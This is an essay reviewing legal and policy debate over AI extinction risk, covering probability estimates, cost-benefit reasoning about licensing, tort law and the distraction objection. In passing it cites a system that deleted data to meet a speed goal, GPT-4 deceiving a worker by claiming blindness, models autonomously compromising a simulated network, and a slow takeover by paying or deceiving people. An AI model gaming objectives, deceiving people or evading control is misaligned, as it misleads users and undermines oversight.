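Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The two Princeton computer scientists published the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they know the physics and have observed thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

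Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions on subjects such as world politics, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure that looks like zero on the chart.

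A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are always right, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. By one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a forecaster who was always right. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI-safety researchers or forecasters, which would raise the estimates of risk.

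Tokson (2024) replied two months later in Lawfare with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, pointing out that governments already regulate risks they cannot measure precisely, including those of climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law.

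He also denies that the estimates are baseless. A forecaster can divide the problem into parts, use precedents to estimate a probability for each, and multiply the probabilities. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which helps in judging whether it will surpass them more generally. Researchers trained one system to sort data quickly, and it learned to finish fastest by deleting the data, which helps in judging whether a more capable system would do what people want. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate, which suggests what might happen to a species that is no longer the most capable.

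This method makes the reasoning easier to criticize, but it doesn't make the answer much more reliable. Suppose one person puts the three chances at 90, 50 and 50 percent, and another puts them at 10, 5 and 2 percent. Multiplying the chances gives 22.5 percent for the first person and 0.01 percent for the second, so the first estimate is more than two thousand times as high. Precedents from chess or invasive species can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

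Tokson also relies on expert opinion, citing a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the tournament, more than half the AI experts gave 3 percent or less. The two results may be compatible, because the tournament asked about the years up to 2100 and Tokson mentions no deadline. But they show how much such estimates depend on the question and on who answers it.

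The disagreement over probabilities matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose that requiring developers to test their models would cost $100 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, while a long halt to AI development would cost $50 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk. These costs and effects are invented. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, as in the example for Weil's formula, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Two of the probabilities in the table are the medians from the tournament.

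| Chance that AI causes extinction | Expected benefit of testing (cost: $100 billion) | Expected benefit of a halt (cost: $50 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $0.8 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $3 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | $24 trillion | $240 trillion |

Testing is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above one in 8,000, so the typical superforecaster and the typical AI expert could both support it, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. A halt is worth its cost only if the chance is above one in 160, which lies between the two groups' median estimates. A government deciding on a halt this way would have to choose whose guess to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it would have no good way to choose.

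The result also depends on how much a policy would reduce the risk. If testing reduced the risk by only a ten-thousandth, the chance of extinction would have to be above 1.25 percent to justify the cost. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this reduction was especially hard to estimate for AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so nobody knows how dangerous AI would be without extra safety rules.

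Arbel, Tokson and Lin try to avoid the need to estimate a probability by recommending "maximin", a rule for choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work they cite, has defended this kind of precaution where a catastrophe is possible but nobody can say how likely it is. But a licensing system would reduce the risk of extinction, not eliminate it. The worst outcome would be the same with or without licensing, so maximin alone gives no reason to prefer it. Supporters have to believe that licensing reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile, which requires at least a rough estimate.

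They also apply the rule only to a "non-trivial" risk of catastrophe. Without some such limit, governments would have to prepare for an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of a danger nobody plans for. But calling a risk non-trivial means judging its probability, so the real dispute is over how vague an estimate can be and still justify a law.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader asked how they could know this if the risk was as uncertain as they said. They give no good answer in the essay and leave their reasons for a later one. Their argument works against burdensome restrictions that depend on a particular estimate of the risk, but it gives no reason to reject a rule that is easy to follow and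 would also prevent ordinary accidents.

Tokson supported California's SB 1047, which he called a small step in the right direction. According to Wood, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, follow safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that its strict rules could burden the state's AI industry as global competition increased. A better estimate of the chance of extinction would not have directly answered his objection, which was about the burden of regulation.

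### Whether general law is enough

Some lawyers doubt that AI needs many new laws of any kind. Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation in 2026, that the law on torts, contracts, due process and crime can already deal with new technology. He thinks changes to the law in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

He describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it badly. In the 1950s, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime and the Senate held hearings, publishers censored themselves to avoid government regulation. When passenger elevators were new, courts applied the ordinary rule that an owner must take reasonable care, and legislatures then added detailed statutes. Many states prohibited anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster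 than 200 feet per minute (a little over two miles an hour), and Minnesota required licences for operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

These laws look silly now, but Dickinson's notes also mention statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors. Those rules were also specific to elevators, and they dealt with real dangers. Elevators sometimes killed people, which comic books were never likely to do. Dickinson's history shows that legislators often overreact to new technology, but it can't show whether a particular fear is exaggerated.

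Dickinson gives the example of ChatGPT falsely stating that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote the statement, but Dickinson, following Volokh, argues that defamation law has never required a human author. Liability depends on whether the defendant published something false and damaging and was at fault. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A company that learns its model is spreading a falsehood and fails to correct it could be liable on similar grounds.

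Liability is harder to decide when nobody can tell why an AI system failed. Dickinson answers that courts have several established ways to handle missing evidence. They can infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen without it. In 2013 a federal court let sudden-acceleration lawsuits against Toyota go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software fault. Courts could also make companies pay for some injuries without proof of fault, or compare an AI system's record with the average record of people and other AI systems doing the same task. Dickinson does not choose among these rules. He accepts that some victims might recover nothing and suggests private insurance for them.

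In each of these cases, someone survives to sue a company that can probably pay. In the catastrophes for which Weil wants to change tort law, there may be no survivor to sue, or the company may be unable to pay. Arbel and colleagues add that courts act slowly, that victims may be unable to trace a harm to one developer, and that the penalties may be too small to deter. They value lawsuits but would not rely on them alone.

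General law also has a gap in cases short of disaster. It depends on some person having broken a duty, but O'Keefe's hypothetical AI prison warden harms a prisoner without any official breaking one. Courts might find a human to blame in many such cases, such as the official who chose the AI agent without testing it, but this would be harder if the agent had passed every reasonable test.

Dickinson is more convincing about how new regulation can fail. A large company has more to gain from shaping a rule than any single member of the public has to lose, so it will usually lobby harder. Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size. After Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Requiring a licence for AI could protect the largest developers in the same way. Exempting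 small developers would reduce this problem, but the exemption would have to end once a small developer could build a dangerous model.

Dickinson and Arbel's group agree that the future of AI is hard to predict, but they draw opposite conclusions. Dickinson says legislators cannot know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it, and that agencies find their own rules hard to update. Arbel and colleagues say that because nobody can predict which harms will appear, a regulator should examine each system before release instead of waiting for a specific harm. Which argument is better depends mainly on whether a mistake can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a bad rule on chatbots, even if that takes years, but it cannot undo a pandemic. For harms that courts can compensate, Dickinson's patience makes sense and a general licensing requirement looks excessive.

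### Whether catastrophe distracts from bias and privacy

Unlike Dickinson, who wants fewer laws about AI, other critics want laws against the harms it already does, and they object that talk of extinction hinders such laws. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of this objection. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on misinformation, biased data and the erosion of privacy.

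None of these critics is a law professor, and they made the objection in the press or at public events. The objection still applies to legal scholarship, because a law professor who spends a year studying extinction risk can't spend that year studying automated welfare decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, divide the argument into claims that can be tested separately. One is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear had attracted money, some of that money could have gone to fixing present problems. Another claim is that technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and members of civil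 society also signed the best-known public warning about extinction. One of the coauthors, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the answer.

State legislation offers some evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophic risk distracts lawmakers from AI's other harms. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The bills covered deepfakes and biased decisions as well as AI systems that escape control. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey from a law and economics think tank, found that most state activity on AI did not regulate how developers build AI systems. If legislatures were preoccupied with catastrophe, one would expect more bills about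 the design of powerful models.

These counts don't show how many laws on bias or privacy the states would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. They also don't measure the quality of the laws or the money available to enforce them. LawAI published Curl and Rozenshtein's paper, and Rozenshtein had helped write the agenda of the 2023 summit on existential risk, but the number of bills is easy to check.

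Arbel and colleagues reject the objection that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from current harms, but they supply the best evidence for it. They write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, acknowledged catastrophic risks while lobbying against many kinds of meaningful short-term regulation. A company can evidently use a distant danger to look responsible without accepting limits now. Companies can also do the reverse and emphasize current problems over distant ones. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention, and an IBM representative urged Congress to regulate only the uses of AI. Companies' interests therefore do not show which danger deserves more attention.

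Arbel and colleagues call the choice between present and future harms a false one, and they use the phrase again in the title of a separate essay, *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024). In the main article, they argue that a law against biased algorithms creates institutions that can later deal with more dangerous systems, while fear of catastrophe brings in supporters who would not normally campaign about discrimination. They compare AI with climate change, saying that people who have experienced the effects of climate change become more likely to worry about the long term.

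A broad alliance may be possible, but its members would want different things from the law. Researchers who study discrimination often need access to a model and its training data to find out why it treats people unfairly. Arbel and colleagues consider a model's structure, training methods and even some of its outputs sensitive, because others could use them to build dangerous systems. They want courts to be very careful about letting such information into public records. They also recognize that openness helps reduce bias, and suggest that companies could report some facts only to a regulator. That would protect secrets, but independent researchers would have to trust the regulator to look for discrimination.

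Salib describes the division among legal scholars from the side of those who study catastrophe. He told Filan that scholars of bias were "basically not interested at all in existential risk". He was not sure why, but guessed that they distrusted the industry after social media. Filan saw a similar division among AI researchers, where the two groups often find each other irritating, though he thought more people now belonged to both.

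Salib's guess may be right for some scholars, but it attributes their doubts to mood rather than reasons. A privacy scholar could also think that the evidence for extinction risk is poor, or that people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm need help first. Salib did not cite a survey, and the scholars he described might explain their doubts differently.

The division isn't complete either. Tokson writes about the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. *Systemic Regulation*, which he co-wrote, devotes much of its account of present harms to scholarship on discrimination. In a footnote, he and his co-authors thank Daniel Solove and Paul Ohm, both well known for their work on privacy. This doesn't show that either man accepts the argument about extinction, but it shows that scholars on the two sides read each other's drafts.

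### Mueller's review and the premises about AI

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech public policy professor who specializes in internet governance, rejects the scenarios themselves. In the Journal of Cyber Policy, he reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI from the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science. According to Intelligibberish's summary of the article, *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced*, he found "a fragmented discourse characterized by bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". He blames computer scientists who understand how AI works but are poor at predicting its effects on society.

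A review of this kind can show that the arguments in 81 papers were weak, but not that the danger is unreal. Its sample also represents the legal debate poorly. Students select the articles in most American law reviews, so a search limited to peer-reviewed work would leave out much of the scholarship by Salib, Weil and Arbel. It would also leave out test results that AI companies and government institutes publish on their own websites, where evidence about new systems often appears first. The summary does not explain how Mueller judged whether a claim had enough support.

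He points out that researchers disagree about what AGI is, and argues that they cannot predict the consequences of something they can't define. This vagueness is a problem for a statute, as the licence proposed by Arbel and colleagues shows. But it matters less for the risk, because a model that can help make a virus is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

Mueller also argues that AI systems respond to users rather than act independently, and that when they go wrong, the cause is a bad instruction or bad training data. Much of this description no longer fits AI agents. The two OpenAI models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network did so without human help, although people had set them the task. His account of the cause is also closer to the AI-safety view than he suggests. AI-safety researchers worry that faulty training will give a system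 the wrong goal, and a system can pursue a harmful goal without having invented it.

Mueller's argument about the physical world is stronger. An AI system in a data centre needs electricity, chips and machines, all of which people supply, so a sudden takeover by a single system is less plausible. A slower takeover remains possible, since an AI could pay people or deceive them, as GPT-4 did when it told an online worker that it was blind. The need for human help also doesn't prevent a terrorist from using AI to design a weapon, because the terrorist can do the physical work. Swoboda and colleagues treat such misuse and an AI with harmful goals as separate routes to extinction, and Mueller's points about independence and machinery mostly concern the second.

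Mueller still wants regulation. He would have the Food and Drug Administration oversee medical AI, financial regulators oversee trading systems, and employment law cover automated hiring. Arbel and colleagues consider this kind of regulation by use insufficient. If Mueller is right about the premises, his approach would cover most of what matters, and the licence would lose its main justification. Arbel and colleagues could still defend the licence as a more efficient way to address fraud and discrimination, but they would need to show that it worked better than existing agencies.

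More capable AI weakens the objections to the premises, some more than others. The faculties that rejected Salib's early paper doubted that AI systems would soon plan and act on their own. The professors in Martínez and Winter's survey, who ranked AI last among issues the law could influence, answered before ChatGPT was released. Both groups would have less reason for doubt now. One of the probabilities Tokson multiplies, the chance that AI surpasses people, has clearly risen. Progress in mathematics or hacking is much weaker evidence about whether such a system would be misaligned, and a capable system that did what people wanted could help prevent disasters.

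The case for relying on lawsuits also depends on how capable AI is, because courts can handle an AI system only as long as someone could pay for the harm it might do. Most objections to the licence apply however capable AI becomes. Large companies could still influence the licensing agency, and they would gain more from doing so as their products became more valuable. Scholars of bias would still want access to models that scholars of catastrophe wanted to keep secret, and this conflict would intensify as the models became more dangerous. A law professor could therefore accept every premise about AI risk and still oppose the licence.
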